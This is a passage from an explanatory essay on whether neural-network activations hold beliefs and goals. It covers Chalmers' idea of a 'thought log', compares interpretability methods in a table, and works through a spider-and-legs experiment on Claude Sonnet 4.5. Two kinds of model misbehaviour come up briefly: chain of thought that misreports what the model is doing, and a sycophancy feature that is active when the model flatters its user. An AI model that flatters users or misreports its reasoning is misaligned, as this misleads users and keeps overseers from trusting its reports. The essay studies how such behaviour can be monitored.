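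The difference matters for safety. If the ideas "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the proposition could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if a model represents that a war has broken out, that representation could be a belief or a goal.

The 2014 translation vector meets at most half of this standard. The encoder produces the same vector for "the dog bites the man" whether or not any dog has bitten anyone, and the network uses it only to produce a French translation. The vector may represent what the sentence states, but we have no reason to think the network believes it.

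A vector of activations can also be only one kind of attitude. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are merely available, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations and available ones in the weights, so most of a model's beliefs would not be in any thought vector.

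As a practical goal, he proposes thought logging, a system that would list all of a model's important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might begin with the goal of winning, then a judgment, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He assesses four existing methods as steps towards such a log.

| Method | What it can log | What it misses |
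|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One chosen fact at a time | Goals, probabilities and any fact nobody thought to test |
| Probes | Whether a chosen statement is true | Goals and probabilities; also needs known answers for training |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of concepts | How concepts combine into statements, and probably attitudes |
| Written chain of thought | Whole statements, sometimes with goals or probabilities | Whatever the model doesn't write down or misreports |

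Causal tracing is a way to find the activations that produce a particular answer. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupt the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. They can then retrain the layer they find this way so that the model answers "Rome" instead, and it will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it does not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

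Probes give better evidence when researchers combine them with interventions. In one experiment, a probe recovered the position of every piece from a network trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The network evidently used the activations as a model of the board, and Chalmers is willing to describe this as an attitude towards the state of the game.

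Sparse autoencoders need no list of statements in advance, but the meaning of a single feature can still be unclear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user, and labelled it "sycophancy". A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature may therefore mark a way of behaving, which is neither a content nor an attitude.

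Natural language autoencoders came a year after this assessment. Their descriptions are closer in format to a thought log, since some describe a model as suspecting or intending something, but many of the statements in them are false.

Some philosophers would reject the project because they hold that only a mind can have beliefs and that a language model has no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining a broader class of attitudes that does not require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This broad definition makes it much easier to answer whether a vector can be part of a thought, but a "yes" then doesn't imply that the model has a mind. He considers the narrower question of whether AI systems have real beliefs partly verbal, since "belief" has several meanings.

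### The spider and its eight legs

One of the clearest claims in the earlier cases is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents a spider while it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". This claim meets Harding's conditions fairly well.

The activations carry information about which animal the prompt describes, since the J-lens identified the right one. The model also uses this information, since swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

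The exchange also shows what a misrepresentation would look like. The prompt still describes an animal that spins webs, but the model gives the wrong number because the vector represents an ant. However, Gurnee and colleagues caused this error themselves. A question that the model gets wrong without interference, with the wrong animal already visible in its middle layers, would be more convincing.

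Fodor's problem remains, because the direction could stand for the animal or for the word "spider". The J-lens ties each direction to a word, so it can't distinguish the two. The change from 8 to 6 shows that the direction is connected to facts about legs, but a model could have learned that connection from words alone. A stronger test would check whether the same direction is active when the input is a photograph of a spider, and whether swapping it then changes the answer in the same way.

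The content is also incomplete, because "spider" is only a concept, while the full proposition would be "the animal that spins webs is a spider". This prompt mentions only one animal, so the model can answer correctly without binding "spider" to a role. A prompt about a spider chasing an ant would require the model to track which animal was chasing the other, and a list of the words "spider", "ant" and "chase" would not show whether it had done so.

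The experiment gives the least evidence about the attitude. The model behaves as if it has judged that the animal is a spider, but it might behave the same way if it were only supposing so. To test this, researchers could tell the model in one prompt that an animal is a spider, and in another ask it to suppose so. After each prompt, they could ask how many legs the animal has and what it really is. The model should answer 8 both times, but it should say the animal really is a spider only after the first prompt. If the activations differed along some direction between the two prompts, and changing them along that direction turned a supposition into an assertion, that direction would be a candidate for the attitude itself.
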